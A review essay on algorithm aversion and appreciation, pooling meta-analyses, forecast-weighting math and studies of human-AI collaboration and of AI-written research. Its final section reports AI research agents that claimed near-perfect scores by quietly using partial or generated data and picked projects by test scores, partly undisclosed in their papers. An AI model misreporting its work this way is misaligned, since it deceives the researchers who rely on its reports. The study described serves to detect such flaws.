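*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled experiments comparing people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human in the same role. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) did the same for consumers' thoughts, feelings and behaviour. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) examined customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) used existing studies to test a theory of when people prefer AI.

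The table gives each result as Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. Negative values mean people preferred the human.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Effect sizes | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 136 | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 172 | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
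| Gelbrich and colleagues | 327 | 943 | 281,954 | about −0.26 (converted from a correlation of −0.127) |
| Qin and colleagues | 163 | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 or −0.50, depending on the task |

These effects are mostly small. If d is −0.15, a random person judging the AI will respond more favourably than a random person judging the human about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no preference. The figure is 36% for a d of −0.50 and 58% for a d of 0.27.

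The spread around the average effect is much larger than the average. In Zehnle and colleagues' pooled data, 95% of new results should fall between −1.20 and 0.78. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about a third of new comparisons would favour the AI. An experiment can therefore find appreciation even though the average shows aversion. The four meta-analyses also draw on overlapping research, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than four separate results would be.

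### Capability and personalisation

Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and think the task does not require personalisation, meaning attention to someone's individual circumstances. To test this, the researchers had coders rate each study's setting on both conditions. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans elsewhere (d = −0.50).

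MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it does at least as well as people, because they think these tasks need personalisation. They also resist it for running an experiment with human participants, which needs little personalisation, because they doubt that AI is competent to do it.

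Either a task that seemed personal or AI that seemed less capable was enough to produce aversion. After Qin and colleagues removed eight outliers, the average was −0.43 when AI seemed capable but the task seemed personal, and −0.47 when the task was impersonal but AI seemed less capable. The overall pattern also held when they dropped the lower-quality studies.

People prefer AI when it seems better than a human, unless the task feels personal. However, the ratings came from coders, who may not have shared the participants' beliefs. Some of the studies date from 2000, when people had very different ideas of what a computer could do. People may also see the same task differently. MIT Sloan's article points out that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal, while the applicants feel that it is very personal.

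The theory also does not easily explain some of the best-known experiments. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice even when predicting romantic attraction, which seems personal. In Dietvorst and colleagues' business school experiment, the task was impersonal, yet most people who had seen both the model's results and their own bet against the model, even though they thought it slightly more accurate than themselves. Attachment to their own judgment may explain part of that choice, but the theory is about choices between AI and other people.

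### Objective and subjective tasks

People may also accept algorithms for objective tasks, such as analysing data, but reject them for matters of taste or feeling. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites Castelo and colleagues (2019) as showing that aversion is greater for subjective tasks that seem to require human insight.

The pooled evidence that people are more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks than for objective ones is weak. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .37). But only 69 of their 440 effect sizes came from subjective tasks, so they could have missed a modest difference. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much each of 93 settings involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotion. Neither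 rating helped identify the settings in which people preferred AI. For tasks that needed a lot of logic and little personalisation, people still preferred humans on average (d = −0.20).

Gelbrich and colleagues did find a strong effect for a similar distinction. Customers responded much better to algorithms when they wanted something useful than when they wanted something enjoyable. This differs slightly from the distinction between objective and subjective tasks, since a forecast of whether someone will enjoy a film can be right or wrong. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less for tasks that involved moral judgment, which is a third distinction. "Subjective" may cover too many kinds of task to predict how people will respond.

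### Stakes

People may also be more reluctant to use an algorithm when a mistake would be serious. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 students at a German university. Each student imagined working for a large company and chose whether to base a business decision on advice from a consultant or a computer program. The consultant was right in 60% of such cases and the program in 70%. Half the students read that the decision hardly mattered to the company, and the other half read that failure could threaten its survival. Students in both groups earned one euro for a successful decision.

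The consultant was the worse choice in both conditions, but 31% of students chose him when the consequences were serious, compared with 17% when they were minor. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .056). It was larger among the 99 business students (36% against 12%, p = .008), and Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may have found the scenario more familiar.

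The result depends entirely on the business students, though. Subtracting them from the totals leaves 51 students from other faculties, of whom 6 of 28 chose the consultant when the consequences were serious and 7 of 23 when they were minor. The difference is in the opposite direction, but the numbers are too small to mean much.

The experiment does improve on a 2023 study by Filiz, Judek, Lorenz and Spiwoks, because it changed only the consequences of the task. They compared low-stakes tasks, such as choosing recipes and forecasting the weather, with high-stakes ones, such as reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. They found more aversion for the high-stakes tasks, but these differed from the low-stakes tasks in much more than their consequences.

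Higher stakes probably make people somewhat more averse to algorithms, but the evidence is thin. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the average was −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for the rest, a difference that was not significant (p = .11). The meta-analysis by Li and colleagues found no difference between tasks that affected other people and tasks that affected only the user. Even when the company's survival was at risk, 69% of the students chose the program after learning how often each adviser was right.

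### Who the human is

Whether the human alternative is an expert explains more of the conflict. In 355 of the 440 comparisons that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, the alternative to AI was a human expert, and the average was −0.27. When the alternative was not an expert, the average was 0.01, so people had no overall preference. The difference was significant (p = .012).

Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary people, while much of the pooled research compares AI with a doctor, a financial adviser or another specialist. People can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer a specialist to the algorithm. In *Who is the expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) tried to reconcile aversion and appreciation along these lines. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites their paper for the view that attitudes towards algorithms depend on context.

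Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to any adviser whose description suggests high quality. Some of the apparent response to the word "algorithm" may therefore be a response to how good each adviser sounds.

Some of the pooled preference for humans may not be a mistake. Preferring the human counts as aversion only if the human is no more accurate, but 275 of the 440 comparisons did not specify whether the AI performed better or worse. Participants who preferred an expert in those studies may have reasonably assumed that the expert was better. When researchers described the two as equally good, people still preferred the human (d = −0.23), which does look like aversion. This preference was smaller and not distinguishable from zero when the AI was described as better (d = −0.11), and larger when it was described as worse (d = −0.53).

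### Advising and deciding

People also accept AI more readily when it advises them than when it acts for them. Holding other study features constant, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower when AI carried out a task itself than when it gave advice that people could ignore. Zehnle and colleagues found a similar gap, with an average of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for limited autonomy.

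This helps explain why the two main experimental methods give different results. People in a judge–advisor task keep the final say, while those who chose the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments had to accept its forecasts unchanged. It also fits the later finding that people are more likely to choose a model when they can adjust its forecasts.

Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's but were more likely to adopt the human's. Surveys that only ask people what they think of AI advice may therefore miss their reluctance to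 follow it.

This seems to conflict with the judge–advisor experiments, in which people did act on the advice and often gave the algorithm's more weight. The meta-analysis found that the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision had little personal relevance, which may explain the difference, since guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph matters little to the person guessing.

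### Attitudes and behaviour

The meta-analyses disagree about whether people are more averse to AI in their attitudes or their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in a simple comparison (−0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour), but they found lower acceptance in behaviour after controlling for other features of the studies. Gelbrich and colleagues, by contrast, found that customers judged algorithms less favourably than human staff and were less willing to use them, but that the difference in customers' actual behaviour was close to zero.

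Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers classified intentions. Li and colleagues counted an intention to use AI as behaviour, while Gelbrich and colleagues counted it separately. In Gelbrich and colleagues' data, intentions towards algorithms were clearly negative (r = −0.245), but the corresponding behaviour was not (r = −0.028). Counting intentions as behaviour would therefore make behaviour look more averse than it was.

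Actual behaviour is also the least studied outcome, accounting for only 92 of the 943 effect sizes in Gelbrich and colleagues' meta-analysis and 67 of the 440 in Zehnle and colleagues'. People who express reservations about an algorithm often seem to use it anyway, like the radiologists who rated AI advice lower but followed it just as often.

Other disagreements are harder to explain. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while meta-analyses by Zehnle and colleagues and by Gelbrich and colleagues found that people responded worst to robots. All three cover similar research, so their results probably depend heavily on which studies they include and how they classify them.

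### Changes over time

Aversion is weaker in more recent studies. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.47 for studies published from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 for 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year, or 0.20 over a decade, which is more than the average reluctance they found. Gelbrich and colleagues also found a trend towards more favourable responses to algorithms and chatbots, but not to robots.

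The change has been greatest in people's views of AI's abilities. In studies from 2020 onwards, Zehnle and colleagues found no remaining preference for humans in judgments such as how competent or effective the AI was (d = 0.02), but they still found one in people's feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19). People may have come to believe that AI is competent without becoming equally comfortable with it.

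The trend may reflect people getting used to AI, but newer studies may also ask about different tasks or describe the AI more favourably. Researchers would have to repeat the same experiment over the years to separate these explanations. The newest studies that Zehnle and colleagues and Gelbrich and colleagues included date from 2023, so they provide little evidence about people who now use much more capable language models every day.

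Publication dates cannot explain the original conflict either. Dijkstra and colleagues found favourable views of expert systems in 1998, Dietvorst and colleagues reported aversion in 2015, and Logg and colleagues published evidence of appreciation in 2019. The pooled average also hardly changed between the early and late 2010s.

### Experts and observed errors

None of these four meta-analyses gives a separate estimate for participants who were experts in the task. Li and colleagues found no difference between professional and consumer uses of AI, but they classified the setting, such as a court or a company, not the participants. A study in which members of the public read about an algorithm in a courtroom therefore counts as professional use. In Zehnle and colleagues' estimate for experts, "experts" refers to the human alternative to AI, not to the participants.

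Qin and colleagues report more aversion in countries with higher levels of education. This does not show that educated people are more averse, because those countries differ in many other ways and the participants may not have been typical of them.

The samples would make it difficult to produce an estimate for experts. More than half of the effect sizes in Zehnle and colleagues' data came from online samples, and only 5% came from field settings. In Li and colleagues' data, 7 of 287 effect sizes came from real-world use, and the rest came from hypothetical scenarios. Gelbrich and colleagues left out studies in which the technology supported a human employee or replaced an employee's colleague, so their results do not cover professionals who work with an AI. The individual studies of radiologists, judges and other professionals remain much better evidence about experts.

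The four meta-analyses also give no separate estimate for people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes, the condition in which Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) comes closer by pooling 32 experiments, but these tested ways of reducing aversion rather than how much aversion errors cause.

New experiments suggest that seeing errors does not always produce aversion. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, expected people to discount an algorithm's advice after feedback showed that it was good but imperfect. They hoped to reduce this aversion by offering advice that combined human and algorithmic judgment. In two preregistered studies, they found no such aversion. People gave identical advice more weight when they believed it came at least partly from an algorithm.

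These participants made the final judgment themselves, which may partly explain why the result differs from Dietvorst and colleagues'. It is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because Prahl and Van Swol also studied advice and found aversion after errors.

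## When discounting an algorithm is a mistake

People who discount an algorithm's advice may be biased, or they may be responding sensibly to what they know. To tell which, researchers need a standard for how much someone in that position should have relied on the advice. A precise standard exists for numerical estimates, and by that standard, people should sometimes ignore the advice altogether.

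### How much weight the advice deserves

Suppose that a person's estimates and an advisor's are both right on average but scatter around the truth. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and a the spread of the advisor's. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. The weight on advice that minimises the expected squared error of the final estimate is

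w = (s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a)

According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Bates and Granger worked out in 1969 how to find weights for combining pairs of forecasts.

If a person's errors are typically twice as large as the advisor's (s = 2, a = 1) and the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the advice is 4/5, or 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is (4 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 1, and the person should adopt the advice outright. When the person is the better judge (s = 1, a = 2), the best weight is 0.2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0 if their correlation is 0.5.

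The table compares the results of using these weights with those of moving 39% of the way to the advice, the average that Bailey and colleagues found.

| Who is more accurate | Correlation of errors | Best weight on advice | Squared error, ignoring advice | Squared error, moving 39% | Squared error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 0 | 0.8 | 4.00 | 1.64 | 0.80 |
| Advisor | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 2.12 | 1.00 |
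| Person | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Person | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.00 |

Someone who moves 39% of the way toward the better advisor's estimate ends up with about twice the squared error they could have had. The same person would have done better to ignore the worse advisor when the errors were correlated.

Shared errors favour the better judge because combining estimates works by cancelling errors. If both people make the same mistake, there is nothing to cancel, and mixing in the worse estimate only adds its extra noise. In the second row of the table, the person's error amounts to the advisor's error plus some further, unrelated noise. The person's own estimate therefore adds nothing to the advice. (At higher correlations the formula gives weights above 1, which means moving past the advice, away from one's own first estimate.)

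When the two judges are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation between their errors, but a higher correlation means less gain from combining their estimates. Averaging halves the mean squared error if the errors are uncorrelated, but cuts it by only a quarter if the correlation is 0.5. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI advice in general. In its model, whether the advice helps depends partly on how much it adds to the information the person already has.

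In practice, people seldom know the correlation. *Forecast combinations* describes large comparisons in which weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that tried to account for them, because forecasters estimated the correlations poorly. A simpler rule is to weight each source in inverse proportion to its past squared errors, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in these examples.

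By this standard, an expert may be right to move only 20% of the way to an algorithm's estimate if the algorithm's errors are unrelated to the expert's and twice as large. This justification did not apply to the trial attorneys, whose partners were about as good as they were, or to most of the recruiters and bail judges.

To use the formula, people also have to know how accurate they are themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people doing fact-checking responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. Suppose someone's errors have a spread of 2, but they believe it is 1. If the advisor's errors have a spread of 1, they will give the advice a weight of 0.5 when it deserves 0.8. They have already judged the advisor correctly, so more information about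 its accuracy may not help much.

The formula assumes that the advisor's errors are honest ones, so it does not apply to an advisor that misleads people on purpose.

### When one error should cost a lot of trust

The formula also assumes that the advisor's accuracy is known. With a new system, people have to estimate it from a few results, and a single error can be strong evidence that it is low.

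Suppose a new system is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 60% of the time, and its first answer is wrong. The better kind of system errs 10% of the time and the worse kind 40%, so the error is four times as likely to have come from the worse kind. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the better kind falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

After a wrong first answer, the accuracy a person should expect of the system falls from 75% to 66%. A correct first answer would have raised the probability that the system is the better kind only to 60%. After one error, it takes four correct answers in a row to bring that probability back above 50%. It can therefore be rational to lose trust in a system quickly and regain it slowly.

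The same error by a familiar colleague should lower your confidence much less. If years of working together have made you 99% sure that a colleague is the 90% kind, one mistake lowers that to about 96%. You could therefore consistently forgive the colleague and give up on the system for the same mistake.

This is a reasonable defence of people who lose trust in an unfamiliar algorithm when it errs, but it does not excuse people who watched the model outperform them in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. The choice between two forecasters should depend on which is better. A system whose expected accuracy has dropped from 75% to 66% is still preferable to one that is right 55% of the time. These participants had also seen the human make errors, usually larger ones, so the same reasoning should have reduced their trust in the human at least as much. In one of the experiments the human was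 a stranger with a record as short as the model's, so familiarity was no reason to be more forgiving.

The participants were new to the task, so they had no good reason to trust their own judgment. Someone who did could have put the model's lead down to luck, because ten or fifteen practice forecasts are not many. The business school participants who had seen both sets of results rated the model slightly more accurate than themselves, which was roughly the right conclusion, but most of them did not act on it.

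People may also lose more confidence in an algorithm than an error justifies. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) cites research in which people overestimated how often a machine was wrong when it erred only occasionally. In the business school experiment, by contrast, people who had watched the model still overestimated how well it would perform.

### When people cannot see who was right

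People can learn from an algorithm's record only if they find out whether its recommendations were right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) study this problem with a mathematical model, using the example of a doctor who decides, for one patient after another, whether to perform a biopsy. A machine makes a recommendation each time, and the doctor doesn't know at the start whether its judgment is better than their own. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient had the disease, so a doctor who overrules the machine's recommendation to perform one never learns which of them was right.

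A doctor who follows the machine also misses evidence about how accurate it is, because nobody does a biopsy on the patients it clears. Suppose a machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. A doctor who does a biopsy on everyone it flags will find 45 true cases and 95 false alarms. The machine has also correctly cleared 855 healthy patients, but the doctor gets no confirmation of that.

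A good machine catches only about 1.3 times as many true cases as a bad one, but a bad machine raises three times as many false alarms. With these numbers, a doctor who counts only the biopsies will conclude that a good machine is bad whenever fewer than about a third of the patients are ill.

The doctor then goes back to relying on personal judgment. Some patients the machine had cleared now have biopsies, so the doctor sees some of its correct all-clears and regains trust in it. Once the doctor defers to the machine again, the false alarms accumulate and that trust falls. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough, this cycle never ends, even though the machine is better.

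When the disease is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake. Most of a bad machine's flags then turn out to be right, and the doctor may become permanently convinced that the machine is the better judge. In the example, this can happen when more than about 65% of patients are ill. These long-run patterns remain even if the doctor moderately mistrusts the machine.

So a professional who keeps overruling a better algorithm does not necessarily dislike algorithms, a point made by ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work. But the doctor in the model is not fully rational, because a careful statistician would allow for the cases nobody checked. The model also doesn't show how often real professionals make this mistake.

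Bail judges and recruiters can wrongly discount an algorithm because they never see how the people they detain or reject would have done. They could get better evidence by checking some of the cases they would otherwise leave alone. A hospital, for instance, could follow up a random sample of the patients it sent home without a biopsy.

### Knowing something the algorithm does not

The optimal weight is an average over many cases, and the right weight in a particular case may be quite different. Grove and Meehl's professor with a broken leg is the extreme example, since the formula's prediction should get no weight once you know about the injury.

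In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) proposed that people take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and always use the same weight, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product, and the manager expects 140. If the manager is accounting for a promotion that will add 40 sales and is not included in the algorithm's data, the right forecast is 140. But if the manager looked at the same sales history as the algorithm and read it less accurately, the right forecast is 100. A manager who always averages the two forecasts will say 120 both times, relying on the algorithm too much in the first case and too little in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the manager's average weight on the algorithm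 will be 0.5, which equals the average of the right weights (0 and 1), but every forecast will be off by 20.

The researchers tested this online by asking people to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which facts the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This helped them see when to depart from its predictions and reduced their errors by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to start from the algorithm's prediction instead of averaging, and to change it only on the basis of what they alone knew. This reduced errors by 34%.

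These results make it harder to say whether experts rely on algorithms too little. Someone can rely on an algorithm too little in routine cases and too much in unusual ones, and an average will hide both errors. The results also suggest that transparency about what a model leaves out may help people who have already decided to use it, although Bohlen and colleagues' graphs had no detectable effect on whether people chose a model.

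### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

An employee may have good reasons to overrule a better algorithm even though doing so hurts the employer. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who sees an algorithm's forecast of a yes-or-no outcome and then gives a manager a forecast. Skilled workers forecast better than the algorithm, and unskilled workers forecast worse. The manager wants skilled workers to use their own judgment and unskilled workers to repeat the algorithm's forecast, but only the workers know who is skilled.

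This arrangement can't last, because if only skilled workers ever disagreed with the algorithm, disagreeing would prove a worker's skill even when the forecast turned out to be wrong. Unskilled workers would then want to disagree too. Weitzner shows that the model can have an equilibrium in which they sometimes do, and that workers' forecasts can then be less accurate than the algorithm's alone. Without an algorithm the problem disappears, because workers can impress the manager only by being right.

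The model also implies that workers will overrule an algorithm more often when it is less accurate. They lose less accuracy by disagreeing with it, and skilled workers disagree with it more, so disagreeing reflects better on a worker. As evidence that relying on an algorithm can hurt a person's reputation, Weitzner cites a 2013 study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

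Concern for their reputation might explain some of the overrides by bail judges, though Weitzner accepts that some could be mistakes. It can't explain why anonymous participants in online experiments reject a better model and lose money by doing so, since nobody is judging their skill.

Some people also object to AI on principle. Irlenbusch argues that resistance can express a concern for human agency or dignity and should not always count as irrational aversion. For example, a defendant may know that a risk score is more accurate and still want a judge to consider the case personally.

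### Whether people do better with AI than either does alone

On average, a person with AI advice does worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. If people used the advice well, they should do at least as well, because with the right weights, a combination of two unbiased forecasts has an error variance no larger than that of the better one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

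Combining people and AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so they usually decided how much weight to give the AI.

In one set of experiments, participants from the same pool used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. Working alone, people judged 55% of the reviews correctly. With the AI's help they judged 69% correctly, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but people's and the AI's mistakes may also have overlapped more on reviews than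 on birds, which would have left less to gain from combining their answers.

The comparison is demanding because researchers pick the better of the two after seeing the results, while a hospital or a court has to choose in advance. Picking the higher of two measured scores also slightly overstates the winner's performance, because some of its lead may be luck. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that people were getting better at using AI.

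More recent evidence counts against that. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models and image generators, with almost entirely new studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI by itself. Without the outliers it shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

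AI agents found the papers for this update, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI from a different developer checked another 30. The second AI agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Neither analysis shows whether people lost accuracy by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice, and both probably happened. The averages also cover very different tasks. In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from tasks where people chose between set options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.19), though the difference was not distinguishable from zero.

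People and AI can do better together when their mistakes differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because the two made different errors that cancelled out. The weighting formula predicts this gain when errors are weakly correlated.

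Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to tell. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without it, relative to the better of the person or AI alone (p = .031), but the researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, so this is only suggestive. For fact-checking, the best policy Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

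## How researchers judge research done by AI

A researcher who reads a paper by an AI research agent has to decide whether the method answers the question, whether the result matters and whether the agent did the work it describes. Knowing that an AI wrote the paper may influence the researcher's judgment, but so will the paper's quality and the researcher's skill at finding errors. Few studies separate these influences. Rejecting a bad paper by an AI is not algorithm aversion, and a scientist who approves a flawed one may have missed the flaw rather than trusted AI too much.

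### Ideas judged without knowing the source

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write new research ideas and to review others without knowing whether an expert or a language model had produced them. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' (p < .05) but slightly less feasible. Unless reviewers could guess the source from the writing, neither aversion nor appreciation can explain the difference.

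But the reviewers were judging proposals, and a proposal can seem more promising than it is. In a follow-up, researchers turned the ideas into full projects, and the AI ideas lost more of their appeal than the human ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Into the Unknown* that the apparent novelty of the AI ideas largely disappeared once researchers had carried them out. Experts may therefore overrate an AI's research ideas even when they don't know an AI is involved.

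Developers have also submitted whole AI-written papers to blind peer review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two successes from 2025. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, after people helped prepare the manuscript.

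Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted. If each weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reviewers also judge human work inconsistently. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

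### Reviews by experts who know the source

Kirgis and colleagues instead asked for reviews from people who knew the question very well. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, and gave each team's research question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and computing power for experiments. Members of each team then reviewed the results.

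The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their scores. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after testing a few that failed. David Africa, of the UK AI Security Institute, found the methods in the personas paper "bizarre" and the writing so heavily hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Both were impressed by the literature reviews and the agent's ability to run large experiments, and both found some minor results interesting.

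The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that either fact could have lowered the scores. Still, the papers do seem to have been poor. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. AI reviewers also raised many of the experts' objections, and the agent's own reviewing tool did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds of revision.

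Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who worked on AI research and policy what they expected. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to show poor judgment by taking shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered another question underestimated the agents' engineering, expecting them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents solved all but one of the technical problems they met.

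Researchers would have to show scientists the same paper and tell only some of them that an AI had written it to measure the effect of the label itself. Neither existing study does this, since Si and colleagues hid the source from every reviewer and Kirgis and colleagues revealed it to every reviewer. Researchers would also need to measure opinions and behaviour separately, because scientists might criticise an AI's paper and still build on its conclusions, much as Gaube and colleagues' radiologists rated AI advice lower but still used it.

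### When agents misreport their work

An expert can judge a paper's argument from the text, but the text may not show what the AI agent did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested this with Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning projects and write them up. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, a task the researchers invented so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data.

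In one experiment, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two of its ten runs with 20% wrong answers, and 97% and 100% in two of its ten runs with 30%. It had used only part of the data or generated new data, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

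The systems also chose which results to report partly by looking at test scores. Researchers are supposed to use test data only once, at the end, because picking the best of many test scores rewards luck. Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores within sets of five candidate projects, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 then chose that project in 49% of trials, although it had never chosen it before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

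These problems were hard to find from the papers alone. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check projects for four kinds of flaw, including undisclosed selection of results. Half of the projects it checked for each flaw had that flaw, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws.

| What the AI auditor received | Flaws caught | False alarms | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
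| Paper only | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Paper, execution logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. It did much better with the logs and code, but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. At these error rates, if only 100 of 1,000 projects had a particular flaw, the auditor would catch 78 of them and raise 270 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. The experiment did not test human reviewers, who might use the same logs better or worse.

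This study attracted more attention when Shah presented it at a research integrity conference on 6 May 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026). NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* described the agents as fabricating results when experiments went badly. Luo and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, reporting undisclosed synthetic data and biased selection, but no sign that the systems had looked at test data during training or deliberately chosen flattering measures of success. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the findings were worth taking seriously and that such systems already carry warnings that they need human oversight.

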